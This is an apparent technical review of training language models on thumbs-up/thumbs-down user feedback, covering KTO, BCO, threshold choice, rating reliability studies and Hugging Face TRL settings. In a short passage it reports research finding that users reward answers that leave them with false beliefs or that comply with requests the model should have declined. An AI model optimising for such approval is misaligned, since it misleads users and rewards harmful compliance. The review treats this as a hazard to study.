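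Each part of BCO adds only a small gain. When StableLM trained on the GPT-3.5 Turbo data, it beat GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers 12.18% of the time with the plain classifier loss, 13.75% with the reward shift, 14.84% with reweighting and 16.16% with both. Estimating the weights with one logistic regression instead of eight lowered the full method's win rate to 14.60%. Even with 1,000 test prompts, chance would move a win rate of 15% by about a point in either direction. The six wins out of six are better evidence for reweighting than any one of these differences.

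The 2025 version, from the ACL conference, covers four base models and adds HelpSteer2, NVIDIA's dataset of human ratings of answers to real users' queries. HelpSteer2 scores answers from 0 to 4. Answers that scored 4 got a thumbs-up and the rest got a thumbs-down, which made 38.65% of the 14,442 answers desirable. Like the earlier threshold, this one accepts only the top score. Jung and colleagues report effective and robust results with all four base models. Neither version describes training at a second threshold, though, so their choice is based on convention.

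### Desirable answers from one kind of task, undesirable from another

In the 2024 version, Jung and colleagues also deliberately created a mismatch between prompts by taking most of the desirable answers from ShareGPT, a collection of people's conversations with ChatGPT, and most of the undesirable ones from FLAN. They varied the share of the data made up of prompts with both a desirable and an undesirable answer.

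Suppose the dataset has 1,600 answers and the shared portion is 25%. Then 600 desirable answers come from ShareGPT prompts and 600 undesirable ones from FLAN prompts. The other 400 answers come from 100 prompts from each source, and each of these prompts has one desirable and one undesirable answer. In total, 700 of the 800 desirable answers and 100 of the 800 undesirable ones come from ShareGPT. The correct weight is therefore 7 for an undesirable ShareGPT answer and 1/7 for an undesirable FLAN answer.

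At this setting, KTO and BCO without reweighting both made StableLM worse on FLAN prompts. The training data paired these prompts mostly with answers to avoid and included very few examples of what to write instead. BCO with reweighting still performed better than the starting model.

On ShareGPT prompts, reweighting helped most when the shared portion was large. This result is harder to explain, because the correct weights approach 1 as the shared portion grows, and at 100% the two versions of the loss should behave identically. Part of the advantage may be noise, since the evaluation used 300 prompts per task.

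If the desirable and undesirable answers come from entirely different kinds of prompts, the correct weight for every undesirable answer is 0, so reweighting can only remove the complaints from training. A developer whose product receives only complaints about its code answers also needs some good answers about code, which reweighting can't supply.

Jung and colleagues also tried two other sets of weights on the three single-model datasets. One weights the thumbs-up answers so that their prompts match those of the thumbs-down answers. It did best of all on the 7-billion-parameter Llama data, but worse than no reweighting on the GPT-3.5 Turbo data.

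The other uses the entropy (uncertainty) of the classifier that guesses which collection a prompt came from as the weight. If the classifier is 99% sure that a prompt is from the thumbs-up collection, the original formula gives a thumbs-down answer to it a weight of 99, while the entropy weight is 0.06. Entropy weights can never exceed 0.69, so no single answer can dominate training. They beat both KTO and the unweighted loss, even though they don't make the two collections match. Some of BCO's gain may therefore come from giving less weight to prompts that almost always carry the same label.

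### Where to set the threshold

No published study seems to compare models trained on the same ratings with different thresholds, so there is only indirect evidence on whether 4 or 5 should be the lowest score that counts as desirable.

In a theoretical paper, *Two is better than one*, Shan, Sun and Wang (2026) ask how a platform such as Yelp should word its yes/no questions so that the answers rank items as accurately as possible. They find that the best threshold for an item with a single rating is the median, so that the better half of the items get a yes. Two items picked at random then get different labels half of the time, compared with 18% if only the top tenth get a yes.

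When each item gets several ratings, it is better to ask different users different questions. A chatbot could ask some users whether an answer worked and others whether it was excellent. With four ratings per item, the best thresholds let through the top 80%, 60%, 40% and 20% of items. This design scores 0.8, where 1 is a perfect ranking, while four ratings on a single common scale can score at most 0.73.

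But ranking items and training a model are different tasks. If 80% of a product's answers are good, a threshold at the median labels half of all answers undesirable, and KTO or BCO will lower the probability of the 30% of answers that are good but below the median. The median is therefore a poor threshold for removing bad answers, though a reasonable one for finding the best.

*Less Data, Better Alignment* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2026) used two cut-offs and discarded the answers between them. Mistral 7B Instruct wrote four answers to each of 13,559 prompts. Three copies of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, then scored every answer from 1 to 10, one for helpfulness, one for factuality and one for conciseness. A fourth copy looked for flaws and could deduct at most 0.15 points. An answer was labelled desirable if all three scores were at least 7, and undesirable if all three were at most 4. The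 variance of the three scores also had to be below 2.5. Only 1,871 of the 54,236 answers passed, split almost evenly between the two labels, and the model was trained on these with KTO.

They also trained it with KTO on several other selections. IFEval is the percentage of prompts on which the model followed instructions that a program can check.

| Data for KTO | Answers | MT-Bench | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
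| None (the starting model) | 0 | 7.41 | 52.7 |
| Baseline data from outside the pipeline | 20,000 | 7.25 | 54.0 |
| Random choice from the model's own answers | 1,871 | 7.10 | 52.8 |
| Highest helpfulness scores only | 1,871 | 7.18 | 53.2 |
| Both cut-offs, no variance limit | 4,297 | 7.24 | 53.6 |
| Random choice from the previous row | 1,871 | 7.20 | 53.3 |
| Both cut-offs and the variance limit | 1,871 | 7.50 | 57.3 |

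Each figure is an average over four training runs, and the standard deviations on MT-Bench are at most 0.11, so the last row's lead is probably real, but its cause is much less clear. According to the table, the two cut-offs alone left the model slightly worse on MT-Bench than it started, and the whole gain came from the variance limit. But three scores between 7 and 10 can't have a variance above 2, or above 3 if the formula divides by two instead of three. A limit of 2.5 should therefore remove nothing, or only combinations close to 7, 7 and 10, yet it removed more than half of the answers. The run without the limit may have differed in some other way, and if so, we can't tell from the table whether dropping the middle scores helps.

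The full procedure also has drawbacks. The model's MT-Bench score for mathematics fell from 6.45 to 5.70. Yao and colleagues suggest that the conciseness judge penalized long derivations and that strict filtering left too few mathematical prompts. The pipeline needed four judgements for each of 54,236 answers, nearly 217,000 in all, to produce 1,871 examples. Developers with a log of human ratings rarely have enough to discard 96.5% of them. With Llama 3.1 8B, the filter kept a similar share of answers, but training didn't raise the MT-Bench score above the starting model's.

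### Filtering by score gaps or keeping them

The closest experiment to a threshold sweep uses pairs of responses rather than single ratings. Kim and colleagues dropped Reddit pairs with small gaps in votes before training with DPO. The MT-Bench score rose from 6.49 with every pair to 6.76 with only gaps of more than one vote, 7.04 with more than two and 7.08 with more than five. These cut-offs kept 83%, 74% and 57% of the data. Most of the gain came from removing pairs with gaps of two votes or fewer, and the strictest cut-off added little. On UltraFeedback, however, every cut-off lowered the score.

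Kim and colleagues' soft-target loss, margin matching, keeps all the pairs. To test whether any softer target would help, regardless of the gap, they also ran conservative DPO, which softens the target by the same amount for every pair. It scored 7.12 at both settings they tried, compared with 7.40 for ordinary DPO and 7.53 for margin matching. The gaps therefore seem to be useful information, although differences this small could partly reflect variation between training runs.

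Margin matching also made the model's confidence more accurate. If a model's confidence is accurate, answers that its implicit rewards give a 90% chance of being better are in fact better about 90% of the time. On a set of human comparisons, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.20 with DPO and 0.10 with margin matching. During DPO's third pass through the data, the difference in implicit reward between preferred and rejected answers rose sharply as the model's MT-Bench score fell. With margin matching, the difference stayed moderate and the score rose.

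The gains from margin matching varied with the model and the data. On UltraFeedback, it made almost no difference for a model with 2 billion parameters (6.10 against 6.09) but helped Llama 3 8B (7.58 against 7.41). On the Reddit votes, it helped the 2-billion-parameter model (5.57 against 5.13). Kim and colleagues tested two sizes of model on both datasets, and the method helped both sizes more on the human votes, which are noisier than GPT-4's scores.

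### A threshold learned from a few pairs

A developer may have a few hundred comparisons and thousands of answers that nobody judged. *Semi-Supervised Preference Optimization with Limited Feedback* (ICLR 2026) describes how to learn a threshold from the comparisons and use it to label the other answers. The threshold applies to the policy's own reward for an answer, which is the average log-probability of the answer's tokens multiplied by a constant, with no reference model.

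Training on the pairs tends to give winners higher rewards than losers. If $p_w$ and $p_l$ are the distributions of the two groups' rewards and $\pi$ is the assumed share of good answers, a threshold $\delta$ mislabels this fraction of answers:

$$R(\delta) = \pi \int_{-\infty}^{\delta} p_w(r)\,dr + (1-\pi)\int_{\delta}^{\infty} p_l(r)\,dr$$

The first integral covers good answers below the threshold, and the second covers bad answers above it. The program estimates the two distributions by replacing each observed reward with a small bell curve and summing the curves. It then searches for the $\delta$ that minimizes $R$, and repeats the search as the rewards change during training.

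Suppose both distributions are bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 1 for winners and −1 for losers. If half of the answers are good, the best threshold is 0, which mislabels about 16% of answers. If 70% are good, the best threshold drops to −0.42, so more answers count as desirable.

The researchers prove that, under certain conditions, some threshold separates every winner in the paired data from every loser with high probability. With 611 pairs, a 95% guarantee and equal spreads, the proof requires the average rewards of winners and losers to be about nine standard deviations apart. The researchers' plots show heavily overlapping rewards early in training, so the theorem is little help in judging whether the labels are right. The practical method of minimising mistakes doesn't depend on the theorem.

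Training starts on the pairs alone and gradually shifts weight to the newly labelled answers, until the pairs' weight equals their share of the data, about 3% with 611 pairs and 20,786 unjudged answers. Starting with the pairs matters because the policy labels its own training data. If it gives a poor answer a high reward, the method labels that answer desirable and raises its probability further.

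The unjudged answers came from UltraChat, a set of example conversations, and the pairs were 1% or 10% of UltraFeedback. The table below shows how often Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B beat a baseline on AlpacaEval 2, after a correction for answer length. In the last row, the researchers' method used the UltraChat answers as well as the pairs.

| Method | Mistral, 1% | Mistral, 10% | Llama 3, 1% | Llama 3, 10% |
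|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 17.0 | 18.0 | 12.1 | 13.0 |
| KTO | 16.4 | 18.8 | 14.4 | 16.7 |
| Learned threshold | 26.7 | 30.0 | 14.8 | 20.7 |

With Mistral, the learned threshold with 1% of the pairs beat every other method with 10%, but with Llama 3, KTO with 10% of the pairs did better. MT-Bench scores barely differed between methods. Mistral, for example, scored 7.7 with the learned threshold and 7.6 with KTO or DPO.

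The researchers then varied the assumed share of good answers from 0.1 to 0.9. Mistral's result was best at 0.5, with 30.0%, but it was 25.6% at 0.1 and 25.7% at 0.9, well above KTO's 18.8%. They interpret this as robustness. It could also mean that much of the gain comes from training on more well-written text and little from the accuracy of the labels. A run that labels every UltraChat answer desirable would help separate the two explanations, but the main comparisons don't include one.

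A toy experiment raises a similar doubt. Prompts consisted of ten random words, and the shortest word was the preferred answer. With ten correctly labelled pairs and 1,000 unlabelled answers, the method chose correctly 84% of the time, against 74% for DPO. The researchers then swapped winner and loser in half of the pairs, which should leave no information about the right choice. The method scored only 56% with 100 of these pairs, but it still scored 76% with ten, which can't have come from the preference in the labels.

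### When the negative label is missing

Some logs contain only signs of approval. *Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback* (ACL 2026) covers an extreme case, where the only data about a person are texts they wrote. Its method, C-BPO, treats the target user's texts as desirable and other users' texts as undesirable, so that the model learns what is distinctive about the target user.

Other users' texts are mostly grammatical and on topic, and the target user might have written something similar. If the loss lowers the probability of all of them, the model also becomes less likely to produce good writing in general.

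C-BPO borrows its correction from positive-unlabeled learning, a branch of statistics for data in which some positive examples have labels and all other examples have none. Suppose a fraction $\alpha$ of the other users' texts would suit the target user. Let $L_{\text{other}}$ be the average loss on the other users' texts when they all count as undesirable, and let $L_{\text{own}}$ be the average loss on the target user's own texts when they count as undesirable too. If the suitable texts resemble the target user's own, then

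$$L_{\text{other}} = \alpha L_{\text{own}} + (1-\alpha) L_{\text{bad}}$$

where $L_{\text{bad}}$ is the loss on the texts that really don't suit the user. Nobody knows which texts these are, but the equation gives their average loss:

$$L_{\text{bad}} = \frac{L_{\text{other}} - \alpha L_{\text{own}}}{1-\alpha}$$

For example, if $L_{\text{other}}$ is 0.9, $L_{\text{own}}$ is 1.5 and $\alpha$ is 0.4, then $L_{\text{bad}}$ is (0.9 − 0.6)/0.6 = 0.5. C-BPO adds this estimate to the ordinary loss on the user's own texts, which it treats as desirable examples. A true loss can't be negative, but a flexible model can push the estimate below zero, so the program replaces negative values with zero.

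To estimate $\alpha$, the researchers train a classifier to distinguish the target user's texts from everyone else's. If it gives unseen texts by the target user an average probability of 0.8, and other people's texts 0.2, $\alpha$ is 0.2/0.8 = 0.25.

The method was tested on five writing tasks with Mistral 7B. The scores below are ROUGE-1, which measures how many words the model's text shares with what the user wrote. The starting model had already been trained on other people's examples of the same task.

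| Task | Starting model | Fine-tuned on the user's texts | KTO | BCO | C-BPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific abstracts | 0.357 | 0.378 | 0.370 | 0.373 | 0.398 |
| Product reviews | 0.289 | 0.319 | 0.298 | 0.315 | 0.353 |
| Reddit posts | 0.253 | 0.278 | 0.269 | 0.272 | 0.291 |
| News headlines | 0.200 | 0.203 | 0.191 | 0.197 | 0.215 |
| Titles of papers | 0.514 | 0.510 | 0.491 | 0.507 | 0.539 |

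KTO and BCO did worse than plain supervised fine-tuning on all five tasks, and worse than the starting model on headlines and titles. Training with false negatives can therefore be worse than training without negatives. C-BPO beat fine-tuning by 0.012 to 0.034. KTO, BCO and C-BPO all used the same learning rate and number of passes through the data, so the comparison among them is reasonably fair. However, the gains are modest, and an output can share words with a user's text without pleasing the user.

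The researchers also chose the other users by how similar their writing was to the target user's, instead of at random. When the writing was similar, KTO and BCO performed worse, and C-BPO needed a larger $\alpha$. When it was very different, a small $\alpha$ worked best, and C-BPO's gain was largest. With less than half of a user's history available, using 1.5 negatives from other people for each of the user's own texts gave worse results than using one.

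The same correction could apply to a product in which users can only like an answer. Meta's chatbot, for example, let users mark answers with a heart, and its developers counted every answer without one as negative. In that case $\alpha$ would be the share of unmarked answers that users liked. If $\alpha$ is 0.9, the formula multiplies the corrected loss by ten, along with any error in it. The estimate of $\alpha$ also assumes that the marked answers are a random sample of all liked answers. That assumption fails if users mark jokes they like but never mark correct answers about tax.

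## Measurements of who rates and how reliable ratings are

A developer who wants to correct for missing ratings has to know who rates answers, how often, and which answers they rate. Researchers have measured this in deployed products and public chat logs, and others have tested whether people who rate the same thing agree.

### How often people rate

Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025), in *Reading Between the Lines*, studied a coding assistant that Google's engineers use internally, where every answer has thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. They analysed nine weeks of use in spring 2025 by 372 engineers, picked at random from those who had made more than ten requests. The data covered about 6,300 conversations and 36,000 turns. The engineers rated about 200 answers (0.6%) in about 120 conversations (2%). That is roughly one rating for every two engineers, far too few to estimate any individual's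 rating habits. Meta's users gave feedback even less often, with about one heart per thousand messages.

People rate more when a product asks them to. *Large-Scale User Behavior Analysis in Multimodal AI-Assisted Manual Task Execution* (Ferreira, Tavares and colleagues, 2026) covers a year of conversations with a cooking and do-it-yourself assistant on Amazon's Alexa devices. At the end of a conversation, the assistant invited users to rate it from 1 to 5, and they did in 16.7% of 30,000 conversations. Such a rating covers the whole conversation, so it doesn't show which answers the user liked or disliked.

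People also express approval or disapproval in their follow-up messages. Nam and colleagues had a language model classify the tone of each follow-up message, and it marked about 7% of all turns as negative and 1% as positive. Two of the researchers checked a sample by hand and agreed with 85% of the negative labels but only 69% of the positive ones.

For *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) labelled every user message after the first in 34 randomly chosen conversations from WildChat, a public log of conversations with GPT models. They found feedback in 30 of the 34 second user messages and in 85 of the 86 user messages from the fifth onwards.

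Most of the gap between 8% and 88% probably comes from the studies' different definitions. Nam and colleagues looked for emotion, while Liu and colleagues also counted rephrased requests and requests for something missing, such as a label on a chart's axis. A satisfied user may also ask for something missing. A developer who treated every such message as a thumbs-down would label nearly every answer in a long conversation undesirable, except the last, which has no message after it.

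Detecting feedback automatically adds its own errors. In Liu and colleagues' study, two of the researchers agreed well on whether a message contained feedback (a Cohen's kappa of 0.70, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect). With the best prompt they tried, GPT-4o-mini found only 36% of the feedback in these fully labelled conversations, and 39% of what it flagged was not feedback.

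### Silence is not neutral

Satisfied users rarely give positive feedback. According to *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025), only 1.25% of user messages in its data contained any, because people often end the conversation once they have what they want.

*ThoughtTrace* (2026) suggests what those users might have said. Participants chatted with a model for ten minutes and wrote down their reaction to each answer where the model couldn't see it. Between 69% and 76% of the reactions were explicit approval, depending on the topic. Participants may have been more generous than ordinary users because they knew researchers would read their notes, but the gap between these figures and 1.25% is too large for that to explain much of it.

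Silence can also mean that the user gave up. Alexa users generally left after one or two replies in which it failed to understand them. In Google's data, engineers whose messages had been more negative were slightly less likely to be using their assistant a month later, with a correlation of 0.15. So the last answer in a conversation may have solved the problem or driven the user away. The context sometimes helps distinguish the two, since silence after a working recipe means something different from silence after "Sorry, I didn't understand that".

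### Which conversations get ratings

The scores for the Alexa assistant clustered at 1 and 5, with an average of 3.44. Ferreira and colleagues conclude that users mostly rate after a very good or very bad experience. Paid annotators tend towards the middle of the scale, so fewer user scores than annotator scores lie near any threshold, and the choice of threshold matters less for users.

The scores also varied with how far users got through the task. Users who never started a recipe or a repair gave an average of 3.05, those who started one gave 3.84, and those who finished one gave 4.17. Some of the low ratings surely reflect poor search results, but others may come from people who were only browsing. No single feature of a conversation predicted the rating well. The best predictor was how far the user got, which had a correlation of 0.26 with the rating.

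Most of the rated Alexa conversations scored above 3, while the Google engineers who showed emotion in their messages complained seven times as often as they praised. The products and users differ, but users also have more reason to type a complaint than praise, because a complaint can get them a better answer. If a developer adds typed reactions to a log of ratings, the two sources are likely to have very different shares of positive and negative labels.

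Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, studied whether users approve of conversations that might harm them. They took over 500,000 interactions with Anthropic's Claude that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025, and used a language model to flag those that could leave the user with false beliefs, or in which the user handed over moral judgements or personal decisions to Claude. In one common pattern, users asked what to write to a romantic partner and sent Claude's text nearly word for word. Users gave flagged conversations a thumbs-up more often than average.

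Approval fell when users noticed the harm. Ratings were well below average where users had acted on Claude's advice or judgement, and these users often expressed regret. Ratings were above average where users seemed to have adopted a false belief, presumably because they still held it. The evidence is limited because each rating covers a whole conversation and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a different reply. If a developer balances the thumbs-up and thumbs-down labels, KTO favours any kind of answer with above-average approval, which would include the kinds flagged here.

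The mix of rated conversations also changes over time. The flagged share rose during 2025, and Sharma and colleagues couldn't tell whether the model, its users or the people who give ratings had changed. They note that as models make fewer basic mistakes, complaints about those mistakes become rarer and everything else makes up a larger share of the log. This makes ratings from different years hard to compare, even for the same product.

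### What a reaction refers to

People may give a thumbs-down because of a wrong fact, an irritating tone, a refusal or a slow reply, and the rating doesn't record the reason. Refusals seem to be a minor cause of complaints. In the two public logs that Liu and colleagues studied, fewer than 3% of answers were refusals, and the share was about the same among answers that drew praise, those that drew complaints and those picked at random.

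Praise can also be a poor training signal. Liu and colleagues found that the prompts behind praised answers were slightly more toxic than random prompts in both logs. When they read examples, they found users praising the model for answering requests it should have declined. In LMSYS, a log from a site where people come to test models, some users praised the model to coax it into harmful tasks. Treating those messages as positive feedback in training would reward behaviour that safety training tries to remove.

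Many complaints also reflect what one user wants rather than a fault in the answer. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, give the example of someone who asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan. They had a language model judge whether real complaints should change the answer for everyone who asks the same question, and it judged that only 47.9% should. A human annotator agreed with 86% of a sample of its decisions. If thumbs-down ratings are similar, about half of them are of little use for deciding what the model should tell the next person.

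In one study, annotators who read conversations to supply cleaner labels often disagreed with the users' own ratings. Ferreira and colleagues had three annotators read transcripts of 100 Alexa conversations, 20 for each user score from 1 to 5, and rate them as they thought the user would. With scores of 3 and above counted as positive, the annotators agreed with each other 80% of the time (kappa 0.59) but with the users only 61% of the time (kappa 0.22). Guessing would match the users about 50% of the time.

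Ferreira and colleagues suggest that annotators are stricter because their average score was 2.7 and the users' was 3.4. But in a sample with equal numbers of each user score, the users' average is 3.0, so the gap is about 0.3 and strictness can explain only part of the disagreement. Annotators also can't tell from a transcript whether the user's bread rose or whether the user was in a hurry. Annotators' agreement with each other shows that they read the transcripts in the same way, but they may still have misjudged the users' opinions.

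### Whether feedback tells a model anything new

Users' complaints would add little if a model could find its own mistakes. Don-Yehiya and colleagues tested whether models can do this by planting errors in answers that OpenAI's o3 gave to 500 hard prompts, mostly about software and mathematics. They had Gemini 3 Flash insert one error in each of four ways: reversing cause and effect, deleting a crucial detail, swapping a name, and flipping a logical condition. One faulty answer deleted every user from a database instead of only the inactive ones.

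A model then rewrote each of the 2,000 faulty answers, with or without a simulated user comment, and a stronger model checked whether the error was gone. The table shows the percentage of errors fixed. The two vaguer comments were tested on 400 answers each.

| Rewriting model | No comment | "Something is wrong" | What is wrong | How to fix it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 86.3 | 89.7 | 92.8 | 95.6 |
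| Qwen3-8B | 49.2 | 59.5 | 65.9 | 80.8 |

The second column, a complaint with no explanation, is the closest equivalent of a thumbs-down. It gave about a third of the gain of a full explanation. However, every answer in this test contained an error, so the complaint was always correct. In a real log, some thumbs-down come from users who wanted something different, such as a vegan recipe, even though the answer had no error.

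Don-Yehiya and colleagues repeated the test with 1,000 real complaints from open chat logs. Gemini 3 Flash resolved 89% of the complaints when it could see them and 70% when it could not, and Qwen3-8B resolved 53% and 26%. These results are much weaker evidence than those from the planted errors, because the checking model judged only whether the rewrite had dealt with the complaint, a test that is easier to pass for a model that has read the complaint. Human annotators also agreed poorly with the checking model here (kappa 0.24, compared with 0.81 for the planted errors).

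The title's claim that models can't detect the signal comes from a further test. Don-Yehiya and colleagues took the cases where only the rewrite with the comment had fixed the error and asked Gemini 3.1 Pro which of the two rewrites was better. It chose the fixed one in 81% of Qwen's cases but only 55% of Gemini 3 Flash's. For the real complaints, the figures were 54% and 34%. Ties counted as mistakes. When the error was the only difference, the same judge picked the original answer over its faulty copy at least 96% of the time. So it can detect such errors, but often misses them when the answers also differ in style and completeness. The title overstates the result, but a developer shouldn't rely on a judging model alone to decide whether user feedback has helped.

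Liu and colleagues report less favourable results. They had GPT-4o-mini write two new answers to each prompt whose original answer had drawn a complaint, one using the complaint and one from scratch. On the LMSYS data, a reward model preferred the answer that used the complaint only 48% of the time, even when the model was also given the complaint. Don-Yehiya and colleagues attribute that result to the evaluation. They may be right, but they didn't rerun the experiment with a better judge.

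Liu and colleagues also trained models with KTO, labelling answers that drew praise as desirable and answers that drew complaints as undesirable. Vicuna-7B's score on WildBench, a set of difficult real requests, fell from 26.0 to 21.3 with LMSYS data and to 24.3 with WildChat data. Mistral-7B's score rose from −19.0 to 11.7 with WildChat data but hardly changed with LMSYS data. Fine-tuning Mistral on GPT-4o-mini's answers to random WildChat prompts raised its score to 56.2. That comparison favours fine-tuning, because its answers came from a stronger model while KTO used only the original ones. The results still show that a developer can expect little from knowing only whether a reaction was positive or negative.

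Training on the words of a user's reaction may work better than reducing the reaction to a good or bad label. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, trained models on 14,000 WildChat conversations without such labels. Their method shows the model the user's next message and recalculates the probability of each token in the earlier answer. For example, if a user demands a yes or no, gets "YES, water is wet" and complains, the extra words become less likely when the model is given the complaint. Training then lowers the probability of those words and leaves that of "YES" unchanged.

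Qwen3-8B improved on all five tests after this training. Its score on AlpacaEval 2, which a model judges, rose from 49.3 to 51.9. All four models that Kleine Buening and colleagues trained improved on IFEval, which a program marks, but only by 0.2 to 1.3 points. Qwen3-4B got slightly worse on hard mathematics and coding prompts. The conversations came from a curated subset of WildChat, so training on raw logs might work less well. Still, the results are evidence that models can learn from users' reactions despite the noise, and they are a good reason to store the user's next message with each thumbs-up or thumbs-down.

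### Scores against comparisons

Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler (2018), in *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning*, tested the common belief that comparisons are more reliable than scores, using German-to-English translations of talks. Sixteen students scored 800 translations from 1 to 5. A separate group of 14 saw the same translations as 400 pairs and chose the better one in each pair or neither. Some items appeared twice to check whether each rater answered consistently.

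The table gives Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Standardising a rating means subtracting that rater's mean and dividing by that rater's standard deviation.

| Judgements | Between raters | Same rater, twice |
|---|---|---|
| Scores from 1 to 5 | 0.23 | 0.40 |
| Scores, standardised per rater | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| Pairwise choices | 0.24 | 0.51 |
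| Standardised scores, 8 most consistent raters | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| Pairwise choices, 5 most consistent raters | 0.39 | 0.73 |

Scores and comparisons were equally unreliable between raters. People seemed more consistent with themselves when comparing than when scoring, but the groups were so small that the difference could be chance (p = 0.16). The two groups also contained different people, which could explain part of any difference.

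Standardising corrects for raters who use the scale differently. A 3 is harsh from a rater whose scores average 4.2 with a standard deviation of 0.5, and it becomes −2.4. From a rater whose scores average 2.8 with a standard deviation of 1, a 3 is slightly better than usual and becomes 0.2. Standardising raised agreement by only 0.05, so most of the disagreement was about the translations themselves, which per-rater thresholds can't remove either.

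Dropping inconsistent raters raised agreement much more. The figures are somewhat inflated, because Kreutzer and colleagues chose the cut-offs after seeing how agreement changed with them. Dropping these raters also made no difference to the final translation system, which improved from 27.0 to 28.1 BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, whether its reward model was trained on scores from all the raters or only the consistent ones. With a reward model trained on the comparisons, the system reached 27.8.

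Those gains came from scores for 800 translations. Kreutzer and others had earlier failed to learn from 148,000 star ratings that users of an online shop gave to translated product titles. Simulated ratings did work on the same kind of data, so they blame the failure on the real ratings being unreliable. *Offline Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback in Real-World Sequence-to-Sequence Tasks* (2020) concludes that users' feedback can be too noisy to learn anything from.

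### Rating scales and their habits

Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2017), in *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales*, had 20 people rate each of 3,207 English words and phrases from −4 (extremely negative) to 4 (extremely positive). The same people rated 180 of the terms again, minutes to days later. In 37% of cases the second rating differed, by 1.27 points on average, and ratings changed more often after longer gaps.

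They compared these ratings with best-worst scaling, in which a person sees four items and picks the best and the worst. Those two choices settle five of the six possible comparisons between the items. To measure reliability, they split the judgements at random into two halves and correlated the rankings from each half. The correlation was 0.98 for best-worst scaling and 0.95 for the rating scale, and best-worst scaling needed only 30% as many judgements to match the scale. For positive phrases containing a negation, such as "nothing wrong", best-worst scaling reached 0.79 and the rating scale only 0.17. Chatbot answers are more complicated than these phrases, so ratings of them may be unreliable too. But reading four long answers takes far more work than reading four words, and chatbot users see only one answer.

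Han, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Baby Bear*, tested whether the design of the scale could make ratings more reliable. Ten people rated how positive each of 100 product reviews was, using seven labelled options, a slider or a blank line to click on. For a single rating, the intraclass correlation (the share of variation that comes from the reviews rather than the raters) was 0.74 for both the options and the slider, and 0.64 for the blank line. Asking about positive and negative feelings separately lowered agreement for the options and the slider. They conclude that a plain slider is good enough for large projects.

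Agreement between raters depended more on what they rated than on the form of the scale. When three people used the slider to rate replies in a conversation, their scores had a correlation of only about 0.3, compared with the high agreement on reviews. Readers can mostly tell from the text whether a review is positive, but their judgment of a reply depends on what they want from it.

Neither paper measured whether raters give most of their scores in one part of the scale, though Kiritchenko and Mohammad list this as a known problem. The best evidence comes from the Alexa scores and from the experts in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, who differed widely in how often they used the ends of the scale.

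When an answer has only one score, a rater's inconsistency over time matters as much as disagreement between raters. Someone who gives a 4 today might well give a 3 next week, and with a threshold of 4, that small change reverses the label. Averaging helps a great deal (the correlation for reviews rose from 0.74 for one rating to 0.96 for the average of ten), but a user rates an answer only once. If developers can pay for second ratings, these help most on answers that scored just above or below the threshold.

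## What open-source libraries do with rated data

Once developers have decided which answers count as desirable, they can train a model with an existing library such as TRL (Transformers Reinforcement Learning), which is free and made by Hugging Face. TRL includes training programs, called trainers, for DPO, KTO and BCO. Its documentation explains how each trainer treats a rating and which settings Hugging Face recommends. Hugging Face doesn't back these recommendations with controlled tests, so they reflect what experienced people do, which may not be what works best.

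### One record for each rating

According to Hugging Face's *KTO Trainer*, every training record has a prompt, a completion (TRL's word for an answer) and a true-or-false label. The thumbs-down on the pancake recipe would look like this:

```
{"prompt": "Give me a pancake recipe without eggs.",
 "completion": "Whisk two eggs with a cup of milk ...",
 "label": False}
```

The record has no field for a score, a rater or the weight of a single example, so developers have to apply the threshold and any correction for strict or generous raters before loading the data. The trainer has one weight for all desirable answers and one for all undesirable ones, so giving a score of 1 more influence than a score of 3 requires changing the code.

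For a chat, the prompt can be a list of earlier messages, and the trainer adds markers that show who wrote each one. By default, the trainer keeps only the first 1,024 tokens of the prompt and answer combined, which can cut off answers in long chats. For example, if a user gives a thumbs-down to a 300-token answer after 1,000 tokens of conversation, the trainer applies the rating to only the first 24 tokens of the answer. If the fault came later in the answer, the model learns to avoid a harmless opening.

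Older versions handled this case better. According to a comment in the code of Hugging Face's *kto trainer*, they shortened the prompt first and cut the answer only if the text was still too long. In version 0.15.0, the prompt's default limit was 512 tokens, so the 300-token answer would have stayed whole. Developers who upgrade can therefore change their training data without noticing, though they can raise the limit or turn it off.

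The trainer also accepts preference pairs and splits each one into a desirable and an undesirable record. The new records don't show that the labels came from a comparison. Developers whose pairs also have scores should label each answer by its score and give the trainer single answers, so that the better of two poor answers isn't labeled desirable.

Hugging Face's KTO tutorial uses KTO Mix 14k, a dataset made by splitting preference pairs into separately labeled answers. It has equal numbers of each label, and every prompt appears with both a desirable and an undesirable answer. Developers who apply the tutorial to a log of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings are therefore using a recipe for much tidier data. The tutorial in Hugging Face's *BCO Trainer* uses data closer to a real log, consisting of GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers with labels based on UltraFeedback's helpfulness scores. Jung and colleagues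 tested BCO on the same kind of data.

### Why the KTO trainer needs several answers at once

KTO estimates its reference point using answers borrowed from other prompts, which leads to two constraints in TRL. Each GPU must process more than one example at a time, because with only one example there is no other answer to borrow. The trainer must also go through the examples in a fixed order, because it builds the mismatched prompt-answer pairs before training from neighbouring examples in each batch, and a random order would separate those neighbours.

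Because the order is fixed, developers have to shuffle the data themselves. If a log lists all the thumbs-up answers first, the model trains for a long time on only those answers. If several answers to the same prompt are next to each other, the borrowed answer may be a real answer to that prompt, which the mismatching was supposed to prevent. Shuffling the file once before training prevents most of these problems.

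Hugging Face recommends at least 4 examples per step and an effective batch size of 16 to 128. The effective batch size is the number of examples that contribute to each model update. It can be larger than the number per step because developers often save memory by adding up gradients over several small steps. This accumulation doesn't improve the estimate of the reference point, which the trainer makes separately in each step.

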